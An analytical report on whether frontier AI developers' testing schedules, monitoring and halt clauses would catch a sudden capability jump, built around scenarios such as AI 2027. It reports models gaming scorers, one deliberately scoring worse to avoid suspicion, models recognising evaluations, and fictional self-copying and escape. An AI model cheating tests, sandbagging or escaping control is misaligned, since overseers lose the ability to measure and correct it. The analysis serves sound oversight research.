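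Nobody in any of the five episodes stops because a document requires it. In August, OpenBrain and the government agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres "where anything suspicious is detected". A month later there are many reasons for suspicion, but nobody mentions the system. This may be an oversight by the writers, but a company could easily make the same mistake if it hasn't named someone to invoke its promise.

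The notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland list the people at OpenBrain who know Agent-2's full abilities. Of the 200 researchers on the list, 140 work on making models more capable, 15 are on the kind of team that runs a company's safety framework, and 10 work on alignment, which aims to give a model the intended goals. Testers could use a similar list in a real exercise to see who would be present when someone proposes a halt, and how many of them would see their own work stop.

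### How much the stories can prove

The stories are weak evidence that any of this will happen, because a writer whose plot needs a capability jump can make one up. Gwern's story lists possible causes for HQU's jump, from a one-line improvement to a faulty processor, and says that such a small model was unlikely to make the breakthrough at all. *Anthropic's Pause* gives no cause for its jump.

Detail also makes a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. HQU's escape needs an unwatched run, live internet access, a vulnerable website, alarms that don't go off and a training run small enough to go unreported. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would occur about a third of the time. At 50 percent each, they would all occur about 3 percent of the time.

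Agreement between the stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers belong to a small community of people who worry about AI and read one another's work. Some of them also have policies to promote. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), by July 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* was recommending an international deal and a "verified slowdown", and Larsen spoke of spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Their forecast could still be right, but a sceptic may fairly ask whether their policy preferences influenced the story.

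*AI 2027* says it aimed for accuracy, not persuasion. The racing ending came first and followed what seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was added afterwards to depict a more hopeful outcome as well. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the work. *AI 2027* compares it to American military war games over Taiwan, which nobody expects to come true in detail but which help planners notice problems they would otherwise have missed. A concrete forecast also gives critics something to check later.

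Kokotajlo and Lifland think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so a year's events might take ten weeks or five years. A response that works at one end of that range could be useless at the other. They also call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming, although the second half of the plot depends on someone catching it.

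The authors have already made some corrections. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. In November they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median was later. In December they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, because by the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be fighting for the lead.

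These corrections are about speed and competition. The episodes that matter most here take place in 2027, so nobody can check them yet, and accurate forecasts of benchmark scores would be little evidence of how a ten-person committee would vote. The authors point to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which foresaw chip export controls and $100 million training runs but also got many things wrong. I would trust them somewhat on technology because of it, but less on boardroom decisions, where they have no comparable record.

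The fictional pause in *Anthropic's Pause* drew a different complaint. One reader commented that the real company would stop only if something specific had frightened it, and would then need to show other experts why. The author replied that the story was about how the world would react to a pause, not about how one would come about. That seems a fair defence, but it means a tester can't learn from the story how a company gets from a test result to a halt.

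These scenarios could still be used to test if-then commitments. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios written for policymakers, says that plausibility was not the only criterion for choosing them, and recommends using such scenarios to stress-test policies. A situation used to test a rule has to be possible and one the rule ought to cover, but it doesn't have to be the most likely one.

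### From a story to a test case

The Agent-2 episode is the easiest to turn into a test of a developer's commitments, because its danger is an ability that a framework could name as a threshold, whereas the worry about Agent-4 is mostly about its goals. The tester first defines the ability in a way that can be tested. For instance, the model crosses the threshold if, without human help, it breaks into a server and gets a working copy of itself running there in at least one attempt out of ten. *AI 2027* gives only the month of the discovery, so the tester also has to choose the day when the model crosses the threshold, which is day 40 in the example run.

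The next step is to remove the discovery from the scenario. In the story, the safety team finds the ability because the plot requires it, but in the test case, staff should find it only if the developer's own rules make them look or if something goes visibly wrong. Everything else the writers decided would happen after the model crosses the threshold, including the theft and the votes, is also removed.

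What remains is a timetable that keeps the truth about the model apart from what staff know.

| Day | True of the model | What staff know without further tests | Origin of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well below the threshold | The last full assessment was clean | Invented |
| 33 | Enters the safety margin | Scores in RL training are rising, as planned | The rapid RL gains of R1-Zero |
| 40 | Crosses, hours after engineers double the limit on answer length | The average score shows a small bump | R1-Zero's change of setting; the unnoticed bump in Gwern's story |
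| 41 | Above the threshold and in use inside the company | A new version has gone live, as it does every day | The daily updates in *AI 2027* |
| 55 | Still improving | One log shows a coding agent copying files to a server it had no reason to use | Invented, after the ambiguous evidence against Agent-4 |
| 62 | Still improving | After a second odd log, researchers write a memo; a rival is two months behind | The memo and the rival in *AI 2027* |
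| 100 | Training ends | Whatever the developer's rules have led them to find | The example run |

The people playing the developer's staff see only the third column. If their framework requires a test on day 50, the organiser looks up the truth in the second column and gives them a result with as much error as a real test would have. If it requires no test, they get their first hint on day 55 and the memo a week later. By then the run has used 22 percent of its total computation on a model that was already over the threshold.

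The organiser can then repeat the exercise with one detail changed. Removing the rival shows whether competition kept the run going. Applying the fivefold range from *AI 2027* changes the week in the safety margin to about a day and a half, or to five weeks. The organiser can also bring back the theft, on day 70, so that the players have to work out which of the checkpoints saved since day 40 the thieves have taken.

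## Whether the assessment schedule would catch the jump

In the test case, staff see the first sign of the crossing on day 55 unless a rule requires an earlier test, so the assessment interval matters a lot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set numerical assessment intervals in 2023 and 2024, and all three have since removed them.

### The original numbers

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to allow for improvements made after training. OpenAI's first framework, a beta published that December, cut the compute interval to a twofold rise and added major algorithmic breakthroughs as a reason to test. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was looser and only aimed for a test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

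Whether these intervals are short enough depends on the safety margin. Suppose that capability rises steadily with effective compute, and that the tests flag any model with at least 1/m of the effective compute needed to cross the threshold. If the developer tests each time effective compute grows r-fold, and r is smaller than m, at least one test will flag the model before it crosses. After the first flag, effective compute must still grow by a factor of at least m/r to reach the threshold.

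Anthropic's fourfold interval was less lax than it looks, because it came with a sixfold margin, which makes m/r 1.5. In the example run, the margin would begin on day 6.7 and the alarm would come by day 27, leaving at least 13 days to prepare.

The guarantee holds only if capability rises in step with effective compute. In the test case, the model goes from the edge of the margin to the threshold between day 33 and day 40, while effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.2. The margin was supposed to span a sixfold increase, so even with an assessment at every twofold increase, the model could cross the whole margin between assessments.

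### How the numbers disappeared

Anthropic missed its own three-month deadline for evaluations within about a year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late, and that its teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. The delay matters much less than the company's response, which was to extend the interval to six months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

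More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same review that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict a margin with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

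The 2024 policy kept the fourfold interval but replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. After that, outsiders could still see the interval, r, but not the margin, m, so they couldn't work out how much warning the schedule was supposed to give.

OpenAI removed its number with less explanation. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no twofold rule or any other interval, and its change log doesn't include the removal among its twelve key changes. Under this version, OpenAI tests models and systems before a "covered deployment", which includes any frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even one for internal use only. OpenAI assesses a checkpoint of a model still in development only if the company's forecasts and threat models suggest a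 severe risk before release.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announces the new version, points out that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This is a reasonable argument for giving up compute as the trigger, but it also supports adding a different one, and OpenAI added none that applies at fixed points during training.

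Google DeepMind's February 2025 version also dropped its two numbers. The company now intends to test its most powerful models regularly, with an alarm level set to go off before the next round of tests. It may test more often if fast progress makes the margin too small. This at least ties the testing interval to the margin, but outsiders can't check either.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) found that nine of twelve companies' policies addressed the timing or frequency of evaluations, while those of Meta, Cohere and Nvidia did not. One of the nine was OpenAI's 2023 policy, which the company replaced in April 2025.

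Anthropic's current text, version 3.4 of July 2026, sets no testing interval either. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the risks from its models and how it manages them. Each report covers the models available to customers on a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. It covers an internally used model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines this between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

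All of these are deadlines for reporting. The 30 days start when the company reaches a conclusion about the model, and the text sets no deadline for testing one. The condition for models in internal use also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, so an internal model that could coach a novice through making one, as in Karnofsky's example, would not start the 30-day period for that reason alone. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

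After a security incident in July 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework again to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. It also said that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it did not specify an interval between assessments. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out the company's controls by stage. Models stay in sandboxes during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start to use them, and get further protections at public release.

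| Developer | First numbers | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute or three months; sixfold margin | 2024: fourfold or six months, no fixed margin. July 2026: no testing interval, a Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Every twofold rise, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: before covered deployments, and at a development checkpoint if forecasts justify it. August 2026: revision promised |
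| Google DeepMind | Aim of every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress | February 2025: regularly, and more often if the margin becomes too thin |

### The example run under each rule

If the developer in the example run schedules tests by counting back from the finished model on day 100, a fourfold rule puts the previous test on day 25. A model that crosses the threshold on day 40 then isn't tested for another 60 days. Under a twofold rule, the developer also tests on day 50, which shortens the delay to 10 days.

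Counting back from the end is only one way to place the tests. A developer who tested on day 10 and counted forward would happen to have a fourfold test on day 40 itself. The last column of the table therefore averages over every position the schedule could have, always with a final test on day 100. For the compute rules, this average weights positions equally on a logarithmic scale.

| Rule | Tests during the run | Wait after day 40 | Average wait over all positions |
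|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold rise | Days 17 and 100 | 60 days | 42 days |
| Fourfold rise | Days 6, 25 and 100 | 60 days | 37 days |
| Twofold rise | Days 13, 25, 50 and 100 | 10 days | 18 days |
| Three months from a test on day 0 | Days 91 and 100 | 51 days | 40 days |
| Six months from a test on day 0 | Day 100 only | 60 days | 50 days |

The twofold rule does best, but its 10 days are partly luck. All the compute rules also schedule most of their tests early in the run. Under a fourfold rule, the last 75 days have no test until the final one, and under a twofold rule, the same is true of the last 50 days. The model is most capable and most likely to cross the threshold during this period.

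The waits in the table end when a test begins. If a full assessment takes three weeks, the alarm comes on day 71 under the twofold rule and on day 121 under the fourfold rule. The twofold tests would also overlap early on, because the team would still be assessing the day-13 model when the day-25 test was due.

Under Anthropic's current wording, the company could publish a Risk Report on day 69 that covers its models as of day 39. Even a thorough and honest report could therefore omit the crossing, and the next one might not come until about day 250. An analysis between reports would come only after someone determined that the internal model posed significantly greater risks, so the players would still have to explain what made them test it.

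OpenAI's wording could shorten the wait to a day or less. Staff start using the new version on day 41, and OpenAI has to test it before then if it counts as an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier. But the developer in the test case updates its internal model every day, and no single update looks substantial. OpenAI's wording also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, though someone has to notice the increase. In doubtful cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides. If the group decides that the daily version isn't covered, the next mandatory test may be the one before public release.

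### A new method on day 40

Rapid but steady progress is easier for a compute rule to handle than a sudden jump. Suppose that on day 40 engineers apply a method that multiplies effective compute by 20. That gain is large but not absurd, since Davidson and colleagues found some techniques worth more in their survey.

The jump takes the model from the equivalent of 40 days of ordinary training to 800, or eight complete runs. Effective compute is now 32 times what it was at the test on day 25, which is eight times the developer's fourfold limit and sixteen times a twofold limit. Either rule requires a test immediately.

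However, the rule requires a test only if the developer knows that the figure is 20. On day 40 the engineers have a promising method but haven't measured its effect. If they keep logging one day's worth of compute each day, the next test stays on day 50 or day 100. They can log the true figure only after testing the model, so the rule doesn't require a test when the developer most needs one.

A better measure might help if it could detect the gain without a full assessment, and OpenAI has suggested one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for shared safety standards. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company favours basing the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts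 the next piece of a text, and a developer can calculate it at every checkpoint with little compute.

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness makes perplexity inadequate for the day-40 case, because a method that teaches the model to reason longer could make it far more dangerous while barely changing its perplexity. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the numbers, since OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code.

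OpenAI's 2023 rule partly avoided the circularity by referring to a major algorithmic breakthrough, which staff can recognise before they measure it. But in the test case, doubling the limit on answer length triggers the jump, and few engineers would report that as a breakthrough.

Discoveries may also start to arrive faster. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in model training as early as 2027. This is only a forecast, made while he was arguing for common limits. If he is right, a schedule that depends on a reliable estimate of every new method's value will fall behind more often.

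### What six months now allows

Calendar rules don't require anyone to estimate effective compute, which helps when methods change quickly. But a fixed number of months allows more growth when progress speeds up.

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much a model's capability grows over a given period. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t days.

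| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, METR's trend since 2019 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Four months, several readings from 2026 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 89 days, METR's trend since 2024 | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |

Suppose the longest tasks a model can manage at its assessment take a person one working day. Six months later, its successor would manage tasks of almost three working days if task length doubles every four months, or just over four if it doubles every 89 days. The fastest trend produces slightly more growth in three months than the older trend did in six, which was 1.9 times. To keep growth between tests the same, a developer would have had to halve its testing interval, but Anthropic doubled its own in 2024 and has since removed it.

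The 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, and is probably at the fast end of the estimates. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months, although the institute used the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest models' horizons are uncertain.

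The horizon is also only a proxy for the capabilities a threshold covers. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model's horizon in programming could quadruple while its usefulness to someone making a weapon hardly changed, or the other way round. Like Epoch AI's index, the trend compares finished models rather than checkpoints. The trend is most useful for checking a calendar rule's assumptions. If a six-month interval assumes that models don't change much in six months, the trend is good evidence against that assumption, even at the slower rate.

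### How short would be short enough

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, made the most direct argument for narrow intervals in its feedback to OpenAI on the 2023 framework. It cited research on induction heads, in which the ability to learn from context emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute. If one ability can emerge that quickly, SaferAI argued, something else could change a model's risks over a threefold rise or less. A fourfold interval might then be unsafe, and OpenAI's twofold rule would be wiser if the company could keep to it.

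The step from five to three is a guess, which SaferAI calls conceivable without offering an example. The fivefold figure comes from an ability that hardly anyone would call dangerous. But the arithmetic behind the argument is sound. If a change takes a k-fold rise in compute and the developer tests at every r-fold rise, with k smaller than r, the chance that the whole change falls between two tests is 1 − ln k / ln r, assuming the change is equally likely to start at any point between tests on a logarithmic scale of compute.

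| Change happens over | Missed entirely at fourfold | Missed entirely at twofold |
|---|---|---|
| A fivefold rise | Never | Never |
| A threefold rise | 21% | Never |
| A 1.2-fold rise, as from day 33 to day 40 | 86% | 72% |

On these numbers, SaferAI was right to prefer the twofold rule, which guarantees at least one test partway through a threefold change. That test might not set off an alarm, though, because the change would be only half finished. Neither rule is much help with the one-week period in the test case. To guarantee a test within seven days of a crossing on day 40, the developer would need to test at every rise of about 17.5 percent. That means roughly nine tests between day 25 and day 100, compared with one under the fourfold rule.

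At that point the developers' objection about the burden of testing becomes hard to answer. If a full assessment takes three weeks, nine of them in 75 days would overlap constantly and occupy every specialist the company has. Anthropic's experience suggests that quality suffers even when assessments are much less frequent. On a three-month cycle, it found that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. A weak test done on time can be worse than a strong one done a few weeks late, because if the weak test wrongly clears the model, that result stands until the next round.

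OpenAI's 2025 framework describes two kinds of evaluation that could ease this trade-off. Scalable evaluations are automated and quickly indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold, while deep dives include expert testing and laboratory studies. A developer could run the automated tests on every few checkpoints and save the deep dives for the models they flag. But OpenAI requires the automated tests only before deployment, so it hasn't committed to running them this often during training.

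A generous margin can also make up for long intervals between assessments when progress is smooth, as the calculation with m and r shows, but only if the developer can measure the margin. Anthropic dropped its sixfold figure because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how wide a margin should be. A developer that doesn't specify the size of its margin can't use that margin to justify a long interval.

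That leaves staff judgement about when to test. Anthropic argues that specific testing methods become outdated as research moves on, which its own history supports, and the engineers closest to a run will often make better decisions about when to investigate than they would by following a 2023 document. But judgement works well only when there is something to notice, and in the test case staff see just a small bump in an average score on day 40. OpenAI's provision for checkpoints has the same problem because it depends on forecasts, and a jump that surprises the company is one its forecasts did not predict.

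### Signs of a weak schedule

A tester reading a framework for the first time can look for these weaknesses before working through any dates.

- The framework gives an interval but no size for the safety margin, or the interval is as wide as the margin or wider.
- Only a release or a new stage triggers a test. Ask how long a model could train without reaching either; in the example run it could be 60 days or more after the crossing.
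- The clock starts when the company "determines" something about the model, with no date by which it must have looked.
- Effective compute is the trigger, but nobody has to keep the log, or a new method counts for nothing until someone has measured its value.
- The interval is in months, and the developer hasn't recalculated it since progress sped up.
- The rule fixes the day a test starts and leaves open when the result is due.
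- Words such as "regularly", "as needed" or "if justified" take the place of a number, and nobody has to record a decision not to test.
- The developer answered a missed deadline by moving the deadline, without adding quicker tests in between.
- A number vanished from one version to the next and the change log doesn't mention it.

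## How to detect a crossing while the run continues

A developer can monitor a training run without constant full assessments by running short automated tests every night and having experts examine only the checkpoints those tests flag. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes most parts of this procedure. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so its report is a good guide to what developers consider practical, but it doesn't show that any one of them follows the whole procedure.

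Outsiders can rarely tell how closely a company watches a run. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that companies should also disclose how they monitor a run, because it can produce capabilities nobody predicted.

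### From a nightly test to a finding

| Stage | What it measures | How long it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on a checkpoint | Prediction error on technical text, benchmark scores, success at parts of a dangerous task | Days for a full comparison with earlier models; a small subset can run nightly | Whether the scores carry over to real harm; new kinds of ability |
| Alarm | Whether a score has passed a level chosen in advance, below the threshold | No extra time, plus about a day to confirm | Whatever the automated tests miss |
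| Expert tests | Whether the model removes an obstacle that would stop an attacker | A few days to a couple of weeks, longer if the results are unclear | Changes in the model since the experts received their checkpoint |
| Determination | Whether the evidence shows a crossing, or can't rule one out | No standard time | Anything outside the evidence; the result depends on judgement |

Perplexity is the earliest signal, because a developer can measure it on scientific text before the model can answer questions. Benchmarks become useful later. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the full benchmark if the score nears a level of concern. Some developers give partial credit or split a hard task into separate skills, which helps with the ten-step tasks whose completion rate stays near zero for a long time. In 2025, a few had begun building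 dashboards that show these scores in real time, but this was not yet established practice.

Benchmark scores can show that a model has departed from the pattern of earlier ones, which is a reason to investigate, but nobody can reliably infer an ability to do harm from a benchmark gain. An unexpectedly low score is also a reason to investigate, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

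The developer has to choose the alarm level before it sees the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on a model it decided not to release generally, gives such a level for most of its biology tests. On one long virology task, the level was 0.80. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.79. That difference is too small to mean much, so a model just under the alarm level deserves nearly as much attention as one just over it.

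Tests with human experts are closer to the real danger. In one Anthropic test, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 working hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders looked for 18 errors, any of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

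Because these tests take so long, Anthropic gave the biologists an earlier snapshot of the model. It then used automated tests to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the final version. That argument may be reasonable near the end of training, when little is changing, but it is much weaker when capabilities are rising fast. The Forum does not yet regard methods for applying one snapshot's results to another as reliable.

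Anthropic's specialists write up their findings on whether a model has crossed a threshold, colleagues comment, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides. The evidence can be informal. To judge whether Mythos Preview could replace the company's researchers, the officer relied mainly on staff's experience using it in their daily work. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on the software around it.

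Two months later Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". As in May 2025, Anthropic didn't wait for proof that a model had crossed a lower threshold, which covers known weapons. It deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with protections against misuse, "treating it as having" the capability.

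The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic skipped much of the manual testing of that model because it had already assessed a stronger one. He finds this reasonable but worries about losing the habit of testing. A developer can't use this shortcut when a jump makes a model more capable than any it has assessed.

### False alarms

Suppose a nightly test raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when the model is safely below the threshold, and each night's result is independent. Over 100 such nights, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With five such tests a night, one for each kind of danger, the chance is over 99 percent. A company that halted on every alarm would halt almost every run, which is why developers confirm a result before they act on it.

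In the test case, the threshold is one successful self-copy in ten attempts. Suppose the developer runs 30 attempts every night in a sealed environment, and a single success raises the alarm. A model at the threshold would set off the alarm on 96 percent of nights, while a model that succeeds only once in 3,000 attempts would set it off on about 1 percent.

To confirm an alarm, the developer runs 300 fresh attempts on the same checkpoint and looks for at least two successes. A model that succeeds once in 3,000 attempts would pass this check about one time in 200. Over the whole run, confirmation cuts the chance of a false alarm from 63 percent to about half a percent. A model that succeeds 3 percent of the time would almost always pass, so the developer loses very little warning by taking a day to run the check.

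The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because checkpoints from neighbouring nights are almost the same model, and a faulty scoring program will make the same mistake every time. Fresh attempts reduce the effect of chance but don't fix a flawed test, so someone also has to read the transcripts and try a different test.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview cheated on two tasks, and either attempt could have caused a false alarm about its research ability. In a task about speeding up language model training, it moved the real work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed. In a forecasting task, it found the answers that the scorer used and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check all the top scores. A model that cheats this skilfully is still worth investigating for other reasons.

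### How a checkpoint can look weaker than it is

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it may respond to a question by writing another one. The Forum warns that testers may learn little from a benchmark before fine-tuning. Testers can recognize this problem when the score stays flat and answers are badly formatted while perplexity on the relevant subject keeps improving. To avoid it, they can copy the checkpoint, briefly fine-tune the copy to follow instructions, and test that copy. The problem matters less in the test case, where the model is already in RL training and staff are using it.

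Safety training can also hide an ability by making the model refuse to answer. Anthropic therefore ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and on a "helpful-only" version without that training, then reported the highest score. A drop in scores from one checkpoint to the next is another clue that an ability may be hidden. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic manually checked the cases where that model's scores had fallen a lot since earlier checkpoints.

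Weak elicitation is harder to notice, because nothing looks wrong until someone finds a better method. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a program that runs on AI chips. On Anthropic's scale, making the program 200 times faster corresponds to eight hours of expert work, and 300 times faster to forty hours. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the standard scaffold, the software that guides a model through a long task. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427 times, so the change moved it from below the eight-hour mark to above the forty-hour mark. Mythos Preview, its much stronger successor, reached 399 times with the standard scaffold.

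This is only one task, and most gains are probably smaller. But later users will have months to find such methods, while a team testing a checkpoint has days. Ordinary mistakes also reduce scores. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens at a time, although they could handle a million. Fixing it didn't change any of Anthropic's determinations.

The Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques and treating a clean result as valid only for a limited time. If a model improves only slightly on its predecessor, developers may be able to estimate the gap from earlier assessments. After a large jump, they need new experiments, which they may not have time to run.

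A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. For example, a harmless checkpoint might score 95 percent on a 100-question test and a dangerous one 97 percent. Chance alone moves a score of 95 percent by about two points either way, so the test can't distinguish a model near the threshold from one past it. If the alarm level is 80 percent, the alarm will also go off every night from the first, and staff will soon learn to ignore it.

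Anthropic has reached this point with its older automated tests of AI research ability. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the top human level on all of them, so they no longer provide evidence that a model is below the threshold. The company also combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index, but few of them are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic calculated that its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. Testers can recognise saturation by running the test on an older model they know is safe. If that model also scores near the top, they need a harder test.

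Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared, from its internal activity, to be largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Mythos Preview, the company had another model grade a sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of deliberate underperformance, then reviewed the twenty suspicious ones by hand. One seemed to be a real case, in which the model had found a way to cheat and chose a worse score to avoid looking suspicious.

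That is mildly reassuring, since the check depends partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that failing to observe failures doesn't establish reliability. The sign to look for is inconsistent performance, such as a model doing badly on a formal test of a skill it shows in everyday work.

### Testing a suspected jump in a restricted setting

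Testing a model whose capabilities may have just jumped is itself risky, because a thorough assessment gives it the tools, computers and long conversations with people that it would need to do damage. Some safety researchers therefore propose ordering the tests by how much contact each one allows.

The model might begin with 100 hard multiple-choice questions, on a system that lets it output only the letters A to D. If the score is far higher than expected, the developer pauses before the model does anything else. Otherwise, the model moves to a slightly less restricted test, and so on up to the full assessment. The proposal costs little at first, since it mostly reorders tests developers already run and adds alerts for high scores. Strict isolation from networks and people would cost more.

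The scheme fails if the model hides its ability. Tight restrictions also prevent some dangerous abilities from appearing, and this problem seems hard to remove. A multiple-choice test may show that a model knows a lot about computer security, but not that it can break into a server. The developer in the test case would have to run the questions first and allow the 30 nightly attempts only if the score looked normal.

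Anthropic has tried something related, though its main concern was how the model would tend to behave. After seeing signs of strong capability early in the training of Mythos Preview, the company for the first time held a model back from widespread internal use for 24 hours. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week's real coding requests and attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

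The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in monitored use afterwards. Anthropic explains that its automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions, a small group can't reproduce the variety of real use, and a 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, also points out how hard such long sessions were to test.

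Another part of the problem was that early versions tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one completion in 10,000. A review of 1,000 completions would miss this at least nine times out of ten. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot. For a suspected jump, a day of restricted testing seems a small burden, provided developers keep monitoring after a clean result.

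### The test case with nightly tests

Suppose the model is in the safety margin from day 33 to day 40, and its success rate at copying itself to a server grows by the same proportion each day, from 1 to 10 percent. If the developer has it make 30 attempts a night, the chance of an alarm by day 36 is 88 percent.

| Day | What the developer does | Success rate of the newest version |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Gets one success in 30 attempts | 2.7% |
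| 37 | Runs 300 fresh attempts on the day-36 checkpoint, which confirm the alarm | 3.7% |
| 38 | Tests the same checkpoint in a restricted setting | 5.2% |
| 39 | Gives it to the experts | 7.2% |
| 40 | Continues training while the experts work | 10% |
| 53 | Receives the experts' report: the day-36 checkpoint is below the threshold | Above 10% |

The report may be accurate, but it describes a version of the model that the developer is no longer training. The newest version crossed the threshold 13 days earlier. A developer that waits for the experts before determining anything therefore loses its four days of warning and learns of the crossing 13 days late.

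The developer can avoid this by continuing the nightly tests after the first alarm and running the 300-attempt check on each new version. On day 41 that check would produce at least 30 successes, so the developer could no longer rule out a crossing. It would then know it had to respond, and the experts could examine the newer checkpoint to determine how bad the situation is. With a better scaffold, they may find that the day-36 checkpoint had already crossed the threshold.

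If the whole rise came on day 40, when engineers doubled the limit on answer length, there would be no warning before the crossing. The nightly test would still have a 96 percent chance of raising the alarm that night, 15 days before the first odd log.

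## Whether the framework requires the run to stop

With nightly tests, by day 41 the developer in the test case can no longer rule out a crossing. Whether it then has to stop training depends on the halt clause in its framework. When METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, it found conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and both in six. Amazon, xAI and Naver, a South Korean company, had conditions only for deployment, so METR found nothing in their frameworks that would require them to stop a training run.

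METR recorded whether a condition exists, which is easier to establish than how much it requires. Two companies that both have a condition can still have very different obligations to the public on day 40.

### Five questions to ask of a halt clause

| Question | Firm answer | Loose answer |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt? | The developer can't rule out a crossing | The developer has confirmed a crossing |
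| What stops? | The training run | Public release |
| How firm is the verb? | "Will" | "May" or "would consider" |
| What ends the halt? | Evidence that the safeguards work | A written plan or standard for safeguards |
| What lets the developer out? | Only a public revision, with notice | A rival's conduct, a decision by the leadership, or a revision that takes effect the same day |

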